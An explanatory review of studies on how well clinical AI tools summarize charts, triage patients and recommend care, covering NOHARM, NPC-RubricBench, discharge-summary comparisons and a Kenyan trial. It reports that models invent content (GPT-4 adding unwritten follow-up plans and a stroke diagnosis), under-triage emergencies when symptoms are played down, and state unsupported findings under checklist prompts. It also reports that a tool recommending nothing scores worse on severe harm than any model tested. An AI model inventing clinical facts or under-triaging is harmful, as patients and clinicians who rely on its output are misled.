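Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) independently evaluated Epic's newer summarizer for hospital inpatients across a health system with seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results of their preprint. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters. The researchers developed an automated hallucination detector on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' verdicts on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671. The detector split those 671 summaries into 40,452 claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations,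 or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

Epic's figure of seven is three times Stanford's 2.33, but the two hospitals counted differently. The detector used on Epic's summaries checked every small claim, while the one used on Stanford's described the problems in a whole passage. The summaries may also have differed in length, so these numbers don't show which product is better.

The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims and differed on nine. If it differs that often everywhere, the true rate is between 8.7% (if all its mistakes are false alarms) and 14.8% (if all are misses). Five summaries are a small sample for that calculation. As in the drug-allergy example, a detector that never flagged anything would score about 88% if the true rate were 12%. Yesil Science calls the flagged claims fabricated, but a flag can't establish that.

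On average, the Epic tool used 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other, so a good summary may need only a few. But at that rate, the tool would use about 12 of the 204 entries in the invented chart, and its summary would miss the CT report unless that was one of them. A summary that missed the report could still get a perfect score on a claim-by-claim check.

The researchers also compared 385 pairs of original and repeat summaries from the tool, and only 37.9% of the pairs were equivalent in meaning. Two different summaries can both be accurate, but at least one must then omit something the other includes. Corrections to one version may therefore not carry over to the next, as with Claude 2's two runs on drug trials. Even so, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification, which seems high for a tool with about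 seven flagged claims per summary.

### Summaries of a single consultation

Error rates look much lower when the source is one conversation instead of a whole chart. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from consultation notes that models wrote under 18 experimental set-ups. They found that 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinated and that the omission rate was 3.45%. The two rates shouldn't be added, because an omitted fact isn't in the note and has to be measured against the consultation.

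They judged 44% of the hallucinations to be major. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* explains that major hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or management. A 30-sentence note would then contain 0.19 major hallucinations on average, or about one for every five notes. A clinic that writes 50 notes a day would have about ten a day before anyone checks the notes.

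All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company, and the study tested their own document-generation pipeline, so they had an interest in the result. Clinicians annotated the sentences, which makes the method stronger in one respect than an automated count. But the average covers 18 versions of the pipeline, and a hospital would presumably buy only the best one.

The location of an error in a note also matters. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) reports that inaccuracies and hallucinations in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summaries of emergency visits were most common in the plan section, which contains the instructions for the next clinician.

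### Compared with doctors' summaries

Doctors also leave things out and get things wrong when they summarize charts. Several hospitals have compared doctors' summaries with a model's, without telling the reviewers who wrote which.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 randomly chosen stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Two reviewers from a group of 22 attending physicians reviewed the narrative part of each summary in July 2024. They scored the potential harm of each error, and of each narrative as a whole, from 0 to 7.

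The London comparison was larger. Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues (2026) published it as *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*. According to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, 12 doctors who routinely write discharge summaries assessed 1,294 of them, about half written by clinicians and half by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Yesil (2026) gives the harm scores in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*. The study was a retrospective review of hospital stays from 2022 and 2023, not a trial as that title suggests, and no patient went home with one of the model's summaries.

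*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports how eight clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital scored 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025. Both summaries in each pair described the same stay.

| Hospital | Measure | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| UCSF | Overall potential harm, 0 to 7 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| London | Approved with minor changes at most | 92% | 70% |
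| London | Harm score of 3 or more for missing or wrong information | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| London | Harm score of 3 or more for requested actions and plans | 26.8% | 51.5% |
| Netherlands | Both reviewers trusted the summary | 85.3% | 95.5% |

At UCSF, reviewers rated the model's and the physicians' summaries about the same in overall quality. The model's individual errors were about as harmful as the physicians' (1.35 against 1.34), but the model made 60% more of them. Its overall harm score was more than twice the physicians', although both were low.

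The London result, by contrast, favors the model by a wide margin, but the doctors there may have been a weaker comparison. Nearly half of their summaries received a harm score of 3 or more, while the average for UCSF physicians was 0.36. Either the London summaries were much worse, or the London reviewers or their scale were much harsher. A hospital therefore needs to know how good its current summaries are before it can apply either result. The London model's summaries also left plenty to correct. About a quarter scored 3 or above, and Imperial College London says that some contained incorrect information.

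The plan is the part of a summary closest to advice. In the London scores, the model did no worse on plans than on facts, and its lead over the clinicians was larger on plans. This doesn't show that the model is good at choosing treatment. It was prompted to summarize the record, so it may have scored well by copying plans that doctors had already written in the notes and that hurried colleagues left out of their summaries.

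In the Dutch comparison, the model's summaries were about as correct as the doctors' but less complete. Reviewers rejected nine of the 292. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* found that doctors at New York University, asked to bring summaries up to a quality standard, edited 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of their colleagues'.

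Stanford has gone further by drafting summaries for current patients. For ten weeks from 1 August 2025, 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received an email each morning with a draft for each of their patients, which they were free to ignore (Stanford University, 2026). The drafts came from MedAgentBrief, a workflow in which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a draft, refines it and checks it for hallucinations. According to epocrates, each statement links to its source note. In earlier tests, the workflow produced more factual summaries than a single prompt with every model the developers tried, but at a higher cost.

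TechTarget reports that the doctors used the drafts 57% of the time. The primary outcome in the conference abstract *MedAgentBrief* was the doctors' own judgement of potential harm. They gave safety feedback for 100 of 384 discharges and saw no potential for harm in 88% of those. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and one rating of moderate harm went to adjudication.

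These doctors knew the patients, so they were well placed to notice a missing diagnosis that an outside reviewer might overlook. But they could report only the errors they noticed, and about three-quarters of the discharges have no safety feedback. The extra checking step may have contributed to the low rate of hallucinations, but it is hard to tell without a comparison group on the ward. Omissions were the most common problem, and links to source notes can't reveal them.

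Burnout scores improved during the pilot, and two-thirds of the doctors felt that the drafts saved them time. The measured savings were small and not statistically significant, with five of seven doctors cutting their median documentation time by up to 2.9 minutes. Doctors who checked each statement against the source notes would probably not save much more.

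## Recommending care in specialist consultation cases

A model that summarizes a chart can copy the plan from the notes, but a model that answers in a specialist's place when a family doctor asks what to do next has to make the plan itself. The NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) benchmark tests models on such questions. It comes from ARISE, a research group led by physicians at Stanford and Harvard, and its latest version dates from July 2026.

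### How NOHARM grades advice

The cases began as electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. In each one, a primary care doctor wrote a question about a patient, and a specialist read the chart and replied. The researchers chose ten cases from each of ten specialties and rewrote the details to hide the patients' identities. Specialists then picked ten changes to each case, such as an extra item of medical history, that alter how it reads but not what the patient needs. The resulting 1,000 variants of the 100 cases test whether a system's advice stays the same when it should.

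To grade free-text advice, the researchers needed a list of actions a model might propose. They asked eight models for good and bad suggestions on every case, then merged duplicates among the 17,278 responses to get 4,249 possible actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action.

Ratings run from 1 to 9, where 7 to 9 means an action is appropriate, 1 to 3 means it is inappropriate, and anything in between is uncertain. Mistakes are more severe the further the rating is from 5. Leaving out an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 could cause severe harm. Ratings of 8 and 2 mean moderate harm, and ratings of 7 and 3 mean mild harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way. Otherwise it drops to moderate.

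The invented patient with knee pain and a rising creatinine can illustrate how the scoring works. The ratings are also invented, but the weights for mild, moderate and severe errors (1, 8 and 24) come from NOHARM.

| Action | Ratings | Mistake | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop ibuprofen | 9, 9, 9 | Leaving it out | Severe | 24 |
| Repeat creatinine within a week | 9, 9, 8 | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
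| Take paracetamol for the knee | 7, 7, 7 | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| Pause lisinopril | 5, 5, 6 | Neither | None | 1/3 |
| Order an MRI scan of the knee | 3, 3, 3 | Recommending it | Mild | 1 |
| Switch to naproxen | 1, 1, 1 | Recommending it | Severe | 24 |

Naproxen is another anti-inflammatory drug and can affect the kidneys in the same way as ibuprofen. The three appropriate actions have a combined weight of 33, and precision and recall here count weight instead of the number of items. Here are three possible answers:

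| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Severe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop ibuprofen, take paracetamol, order an MRI | 96% | 76% | 85% | None |
| Repeat creatinine, take paracetamol | 100% | 27% | 43% | Omission |
| Stop ibuprofen, repeat creatinine, switch to naproxen | 57% | 97% | 72% | Commission |

The first answer has a precision of 25/26 and a recall of 25/33. The second answer contains only good advice, so a line-by-line check would find no errors, but it could cause severe harm because it leaves the patient on ibuprofen. The third answer contains a severe error, yet its F1 is much higher than the second's, so the rate of severe harm has to be reported separately.

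In the real benchmark, a program built on two Gemini models matches each answer to the list. Its chance-corrected agreement with physicians was 0.80, about the same as the physicians' agreement with each other (0.78).

### Severe errors are mostly omissions

The researchers tested 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools that use RAG with medical articles or guidelines. Following the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, and their advice was more robust across the altered variants.

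More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the share was higher for weaker models. Strict grading may explain some of these omissions, since the program often counts an action as missing if the answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions, severe or not, involved counselling or follow-up, which a specialist might also leave unsaid. However, the instructions called for complete advice, and an omission counted as severe only if three physicians had independently given that action the top rating.

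The models also made harmful recommendations. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wanted to continue, and her next dose was two weeks away. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling that dose, involving her oncologist before any further dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The grader found no errors in that answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a weaker answer, which was to go ahead with the infusion at a slower rate, after giving her drugs to dampen a reaction.

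Having a second model review the advice sometimes helped. Reviews by a different company's model worked better than self-review, although the strength of the final reviewer mattered more.

Models have improved since the first NOHARM tests, but comparable scores for the newest ones are scarce. Phull (2026) reports in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that Doximity's clinical tool beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on the benchmark, but gives no scores. Phull is Doximity's chief medical officer. On a separate healthcare index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 61, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 52, but these scores aren't rates of harm. Omissions seem to persist in new models. In Artificial Analysis's test on medical records, the best accuracy score is 98.9%, but the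 best completeness score is only 64.8%.

### The cost of giving no advice

The researchers also scored an answer that recommends nothing. It can't contain an error of commission, yet it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested. In those cases, the list included at least one action that all three physicians considered dangerous to leave out.

This is a problem for anyone who would withhold advice to avoid harm. A tool that only returned facts from the chart would make no recommendations, so under these rules it would score the same 37%, however accurate its facts were. By comparison, even the worst system reduced the share of cases with potential for severe harm by a third, and the best reduced it by 92%.

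A hospital might still care more about harm caused by a tool's advice than about harm the tool failed to prevent. NOHARM's figures allow a rough estimate of how much more it would have to care. Suppose that a fifth of the worst system's severe-harm cases came from harmful recommendations and the rest from omissions. Doing nothing would then be preferable only if harm from a bad recommendation counted at least 3.5 times as much as harm from an omission:

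(37 − 0.8 × 24.6) / (0.2 × 24.6) ≈ 3.5

For the safest system, the factor would have to be about 13 even if all its severe errors were harmful recommendations (37 / 2.9).

The 37% figure overstates the harm of withholding a tool's advice, because the patient still has a doctor, who might stop the ibuprofen without being told to or wait for the specialist's reply. The cases also came from doctors who had already decided they needed help. In ordinary visits for colds and sore backs, doing nothing would be right much more often.

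### Doctors with and without a model

A fairer comparison is with a doctor who has no AI tool, and the NOHARM team ran a randomized study that included this comparison. In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. For two cases they could use internet searches and reference works but no AI. For another two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the remaining two they could use anything they liked, including commercial clinical tools. Every doctor worked under every condition (a crossover design), so differences in skill between doctors largely cancel out. The order of the conditions varied so that practice or tiredness wouldn't favor one of them. The same program graded all 606 plans.

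Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that didn't. The gain was modest, and the assisted doctors still scored below the leading models working alone. One reason is that many of them barely used the AI. Seventy-two of the 101 exchanged messages with the GPT-5.4 assistant, sending an average of 1.8 per case when they used it. Plans written with AI scored much higher than those written without it, but this is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison, because the doctors who chose to use AI may have differed in skill.

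Another reason, seen in the chat transcripts, is that GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the doctor then left out of the plan. The researchers calculated that if the doctors had added every suggestion, good or bad, the resulting plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's own advice, so the doctors and the model evidently missed different things.

That calculation probably overstates what a clinic would gain. The scoring rewards complete lists, and a doctor may not write down something obvious, such as telling the patient to come back if the pain gets worse. Every added test or referral also takes time, but NOHARM's raters considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost or workload.

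### When wording changes the advice

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark that does count unnecessary care. It uses three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. It defines "harm" as a patient missing needed care and "overburden" as advice that escalates care unnecessarily. Most of the five models tested had higher overburden rates than physicians did.

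The benchmark has 6,232 scenarios, many of them reworded versions of the same case. Some versions swap or remove the patient's gender, and others make the description more emotional or hesitant. The reference standard is the majority view of three physicians who read the original wording.

On the original cases, GPT-4o was 91.7% accurate and physicians were 90.5% accurate, although the physicians' score is probably inflated because their own votes determined which answers counted as correct. When the descriptions became more colourful, accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 15.9 for Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model.

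A more emotional description might suggest a sicker patient, so changing the advice could be reasonable. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after rewording. Averaged over the four kinds of rewording, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while physicians gained 0.8. The physicians' small change isn't surprising, since the researchers selected cases where their majority answer held. The models' losses are more informative, but all five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.

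Wording also mattered in a test of ChatGPT Health, the consumer tool OpenAI launched in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the test, in which researchers wrote 60 scenarios and presented each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. The conditions varied details such as the patient's race and gender, barriers such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgently each patient needed care.

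The main safety failure in this study was under-triage, or directing someone to less urgent care than the physicians had chosen. The tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies, according to the abstract reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Pulse Today reports that the tool told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, or impending respiratory failure to be seen within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately at an emergency department. The tool also correctly identified only 35% of non-urgent cases.

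*ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the odds of less urgent advice were about 12 times as high when someone in the scenario played down the symptoms. Race and gender had no significant effect. Messages directing people to a suicide crisis line were also unreliable. Mount Sinai says they appeared more consistently in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

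In one asthma scenario, the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. An extraction test would have given it credit for finding those signs. The error was in deciding what to do about them, so checking the explanation's facts against the patient's message would not have revealed it.

OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool and that the company keeps updating the model. Written scenarios leave out the follow-up questions a user might answer, and researchers choose difficult cases on purpose, so the 52% figure does not estimate how often the tool mishandles real emergencies. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that it now measures progress with realistic conversations and physician-written criteria that include appropriate escalation. Those are different tests, so better scores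 on them would not show that the tool now handles the asthma scenario correctly.

### Frequent hallucinations and serious ones

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested whether counting hallucinations is a good way to measure dangerous advice in orthodontics. They put 100 questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Forty-five of the questions mentioned something invented, such as a bracket system or a treatment protocol. The models received no source documents, so "hallucination" here means content without verifiable support, including citations that the researchers could not confirm.

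Of the 500 responses, 89.8% contained a hallucination, but only 13.0% contained an error that could change a patient's treatment. Most of the rest had citation problems, such as untraceable references, which make an answer harder to check. An invented protocol is more serious because someone might use it on a patient.

The models also differed much more in their hallucination rates than in their rates of clinically consequential errors. Hallucination rates ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3, which also gave more than three times as many citations per answer. Rates of clinically consequential errors ranged only from 10% to 16%. With 100 questions, the study had little power to detect differences that small, so it doesn't show that the models are equally safe. Still, the results show that a large gap in hallucination rates may mostly reflect how often and how carefully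 models cite references.

The most serious errors appeared in 26.7% of responses to questions that mentioned something invented and in 1.8% of responses to other questions. The scoring rules exaggerate this difference, because a response could count as describing a fabricated protocol only if the question contained a fabrication. Allaf and Ozcan also chose their own definition of a serious error after their main analysis. Under other definitions they tried, hallucinations were 2.1 to 7.9 times as common as serious errors.

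Hallucination counts also miss omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. A model that wrote less could lower its hallucination rate but become more dangerous if it left out the instruction to stop ibuprofen.

### Patient outcomes

These benchmarks measure the harm that could result if someone followed the advice, not harm that was observed. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, also cautions that strong results on written cases don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care.

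*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by Penda Health and OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits to Penda's primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics are staffed by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. Some used AI Consult, a tool that reads what the officer types into the patient's record and offers advice without being asked. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, though fewer errors in the records do not necessarily mean healthier patients.

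In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025, they randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the GPT-4o-based tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Experts reviewing 2,000 visits found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the group with the tool, so the advice seems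 to have improved decisions without detectably improving short-term outcomes.

In the same trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. It rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. If they followed bad advice as readily as good, they would have fully followed about eight of the 42 bad outputs.

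Ignoring good advice was probably the more common problem. The panel considered the officer's response to the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so they disregarded some or all of it in at least 521 of the unjustified cases. Much of the tool's useful advice went unused, as with the American physicians and GPT-5.4.

Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 hospitalizations and deaths to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms but much less so about rare ones, since detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also excluded people who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, so it left out many of the patients whom the kind of under-triage seen in ChatGPT Health would harm most. The officers without the tool already worked in a network with regular audits and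 feedback, so the same advice might have a larger effect, good or bad, in a clinic with less supervision.

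## Extraction and decisions tested on the same patients

The studies of stroke reports and the NOHARM consultations used different patients, different models and different definitions of an error, so a gap between their error rates could come from any of these differences. Suppose a model gets 95% of simple charts right and 75% of complicated ones, whether it is extracting or advising. If one team tests extraction on simple charts and another tests advice on complicated ones, extraction will look 20 percentage points more accurate only because its charts were simpler.

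The strongest comparison keeps the patients, model and graders the same and changes only the task, so a messy chart affects both scores. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, a study from Bucharest, similarly compared a model's choice of antibiotics with the doctor's choice for the same admission. Few researchers have compared extraction with decisions this way, and the best example comes from cancer care.

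### One answer, five scores

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced NPC-RubricBench, a benchmark based on the records of 405 patients at two Chinese hospitals. The patients had nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose. The researchers divided each patient's care into six phases, from the first tests to follow-up after treatment, and picked one decision point per phase. Each case included only what the doctors had on file at that point. The researchers tested 30 models on the resulting 941 cases.

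Three radiation oncologists led the writing of the 17,688 grading criteria, about 19 per case. Each criterion belongs to one of five scores. The evidence score measures whether the answer identifies and uses the key facts in the record, and the decision score measures whether the judgement or plan is appropriate. The other three cover the patient's current status, faithfulness to the record and safety rules.

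The model writes one answer, and all five scores grade it. This controls for more than two separate tasks would, but it also means that the evidence score isn't purely a measure of extraction. An answer that recommends the right treatment without mentioning the scan that justifies it loses marks for evidence, even if the model read the scan correctly.

Another language model did the grading. For evidence, status and decisions, it marked each criterion as met, partly met, omitted or wrong, and the score is

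100 × (met + 0.5 × partly met − 0.5 × wrong) / number of criteria

with anything below zero counted as zero. Suppose an answer has four decision criteria, and the model gets two right and two wrong. Its score is 100 × (2 − 1) / 4 = 25. If it had left out the two it got wrong, it would have scored 50, so the formula rewards abstention over a bad guess. Faithfulness and safety criteria are simply met or not met.

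To check the grading model, three physicians also marked 108 of the answers. The model gave the same mark as a physician 80% of the time, and the physicians agreed with each other 84% of the time.

### Good evidence, bad decisions

GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, had the highest overall decision score. Its results varied a lot between phases:

| Phase | Evidence | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | 94.3 | 96.7 |
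| Diagnosis | 96.3 | 94.7 |
| Staging | 90.0 | 54.2 |
| Treatment | 82.6 | 94.3 |

In diagnosis there is almost no gap, probably because the pathology report usually gives the answer, so the decision is close to copying.

Staging classifies how far the cancer has spread, with one category each for the main tumour, the lymph nodes and distant spread. The models had to work out these categories from descriptions of scans. They misjudged which structures the tumour had invaded, counted harmless-looking lymph nodes as cancerous, or combined the categories by the wrong rules. Gemini 3.1, the best model at staging, had a decision score of only 56.0.

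The penalty for wrong answers makes the staging gap look larger. GPT-5.1 got 29.4% of the staging decision criteria wrong. Without the penalty, its score would have been at most about 69 (54.2 + 0.5 × 29.4), still far below its evidence score.

Tumour stage is also a standard field in cancer databases. Unless a specialist has already written the stage in the notes, as specialists at Mount Sinai had done with Montreal codes, filling in the field requires the kind of decision on which these models performed worst.

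The gap reverses for treatment, where GPT-5.1 usually made the right recommendation but left out some of the evidence for it. Across all 30 models, answers omitted 25.7% of the evidence that the treatment criteria called for. When an answer gives good advice but omits evidence, a doctor has less to check the advice against.

A high evidence score is also a poor predictor of which model gives better advice. HealthGPT-Pro-4B, a small medical model, scored 93.1 for evidence when choosing tests, about the same as GPT-5.1, but its decision score was 37.3, compared with 96.7 for GPT-5.1. In treatment, another medical model, Baichuan-M2-32B, scored eight points higher than GPT-5.1 on evidence but 25 points lower on decisions.

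The type of mistake changed between phases too. These are the shares of decision criteria that the models omitted or got wrong, pooled across all 30:

| Phase | Omitted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| Diagnosis | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| Staging | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Treatment | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| Side effects | 16.6% | 7.1% |
| Follow-up | 30.4% | 1.0% |

Outside diagnosis and staging, omissions were the most common error, as in NOHARM. When choosing tests, models often proposed a biopsy and scans but left out hepatitis B screening or the hearing and dental checks that patients need before treatment.

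Unlike NOHARM, this benchmark doesn't weight mistakes by severity. Forgetting a dental check lowers the score as much as forgetting chemotherapy if the answers are graded on the same number of criteria. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately added less common situations, and they caution that their rates don't estimate errors or harm in ordinary practice. All the patients had one type of cancer, so the pattern across phases may not hold for other diseases.

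### Checklists improve decisions but lower faithfulness

The researchers asked for each decision in three ways. The broad request, which was the same in every phase, was to assess the patient and determine the next step. The focused request, which produced the scores above, named the task, such as determining the stage. The checklist request also listed what the answer should contain, such as each staging category with its supporting evidence. The records and criteria were the same for all three requests.

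All 30 models had lower average decision scores on the broad request than on the focused one, with a median drop of 10.5 points. Scores fell partly because the grading criteria still covered things the broad request hadn't specifically asked for. But a busy doctor may well ask "what next?" and expect a complete answer.

The checklist raised the decision scores of 28 of the 30 models, but the median gain across all 30 was only 2.2 points. It also lowered the faithfulness scores of 28 models and the safety scores of 19. Even among treatment answers whose decision scores rose, about 24% became less faithful and 23% scored lower on safety.

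In one case about side effects, the checklist improved a model's answer by leading it to grade the patient's mouth inflammation and plan a reassessment. But the model also stated that the patient had an inflamed oesophagus, which nobody had confirmed, and recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing whether the patient was still receiving it.

A likely explanation is that a list of headings encourages a model to write something under each one, whether or not the record supports it. Database forms are lists of headings too, and Llama 3.1 70B had the same problem when it filled in fields that the prostate cancer reference left empty. A checklist for an adviser therefore needs an explicit option for items the record doesn't settle.

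A model can also have a high average score and still often fail individual criteria. When recommending treatment, one version of Qwen3.6-27B had an average safety score of 95.1 but failed at least one safety criterion in 26.6% of cases. Faithfulness failures were most common late in a patient's care. The median model failed at least one faithfulness criterion in 7.5% of diagnosis cases and 50.6% of follow-up cases.

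### Invented plans in emergency summaries

Earlier work at UCSF had already found that false content clustered in statements about future care. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, researchers gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 an emergency doctor's note from each of 100 visits. They asked for a discharge summary and told the model not to add anything that wasn't in the note. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary.

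Only 33% of the summaries had no errors. Inaccuracies appeared in 10%, hallucinations in 42% and omissions of relevant facts in 47%. The researchers' breakdown of the errors shows why so much of the false content was in the plan section. They list 48 hallucinations. Fifteen of these filled gaps where someone had removed details to protect the patient's privacy, which wouldn't happen with an ordinary note. Of the other 33, 27 concerned what should happen after the visit:

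- 11 gave details of specialist follow-up that the note didn't contain.
- 7 told the patient when to return to the emergency department.
- 9 covered medication plans, visits to the family doctor or other instructions.

The model was asked to condense a note, and most of what it invented was advice. The researchers say the follow-up instructions were often appropriate for the diagnosis, and counted as hallucinations only because the doctor hadn't written them down. Telling someone with chest pain to come back if it gets worse is unfaithful to the note but probably correct. An invented rheumatology referral is more of a problem, because the family doctor may assume someone has arranged it.

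An emergency physician scored the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7, and the average error scored 0.57. The researchers' lists add up to 122 errors, so the average summary had a total score of about 0.7. Three errors scored 4 or more, meaning potential for permanent harm or worse. In the most serious, GPT-4 filled a gap where text had been removed for privacy by writing that the patient had vertigo, likely from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. In the other two, it left out an emergency stroke alert and a measurement of eye pressure.

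Some evidence suggests that plans remain a weak spot in newer systems. Stanford's review of ChatEHR errors in July 2025 also found wrongly inferred care plans, and the models in NPC-RubricBench were least faithful in follow-up. In the London discharge summaries, however, GPT-4o mini did no worse on plans than on facts. A reader with little time should still check the plan first for invented content, but should check other sections too, because GPT-4's omissions at UCSF were concentrated in the physical examination and the history of the complaint.

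### Recommendations from the same emergency department

Some of the same researchers also tested whether a model could make the decisions. In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4-turbo the history and examination from the emergency doctor's note and asked whether the patient should be admitted, have a scan or X-ray, or receive antibiotics. They tested each question on 1,000 visits with a realistic mix of outcomes and compared the model's answers with what had happened. A resident physician answered the same questions.

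| Question | GPT-4-turbo, four prompts | Resident | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 43–58% | 83% | 76% |
| Imaging | 74% | 79% | 63% |
| Antibiotics | 82–83% | 78% | 83% |

The last column is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, calculated from the study's counts. GPT-4-turbo was more accurate than the resident on antibiotics, but a program that never recommended them would have been too.

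The model recommended admission far too often. With the simplest prompt, it would have admitted 805 of the 1,000 patients, while the hospital admitted 238. It missed only one of those 238, while the resident missed 87. Accuracy counts a needless admission and a missed one as equally bad, so it can't show which set of mistakes would hurt patients more. The reference standard also assumes that the hospital was right, so if a doctor prescribed antibiotics for a virus, a model that advised against them was marked wrong.

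The 33% of summaries without errors can't be compared directly with the 43% to 58% accuracy on admission, so these figures don't show that GPT-4 was better at advising than at summarizing. Reviewers checked each of a summary's ten parts for three kinds of error, and a summary counted as error-free only if it passed all 30 checks, whereas each admission decision was checked only once. Across 3,000 checks of the summaries, reviewers found 122 errors, a rate of about 4%.

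The patients and inputs also differed. The summary study included only people who went home, so the right answer to the admission question would have been "no" for all of them. GPT-4 summarized the doctor's whole note, while GPT-4-turbo, a later version, gave advice from only two sections. The researchers scored potential harm for the summaries but not for the recommendations. Although these studies came from the same department, they are much weaker evidence about extraction and advice than NPC-RubricBench is.

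Both sets of scores are also out of date. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which an AI system chose the correct diagnosis in complex emergency cases more often than attending physicians did. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models now outscore most physicians on structured clinical evaluations, although nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated scenarios.

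### MedHELM's scores by category

MedHELM, a large set of medical benchmarks from Stanford, appears to offer a more direct comparison. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models, all from 2024 or early 2025, on 37 benchmarks and averaged their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, within each of five categories.

| Category | Weakest to strongest model |
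|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

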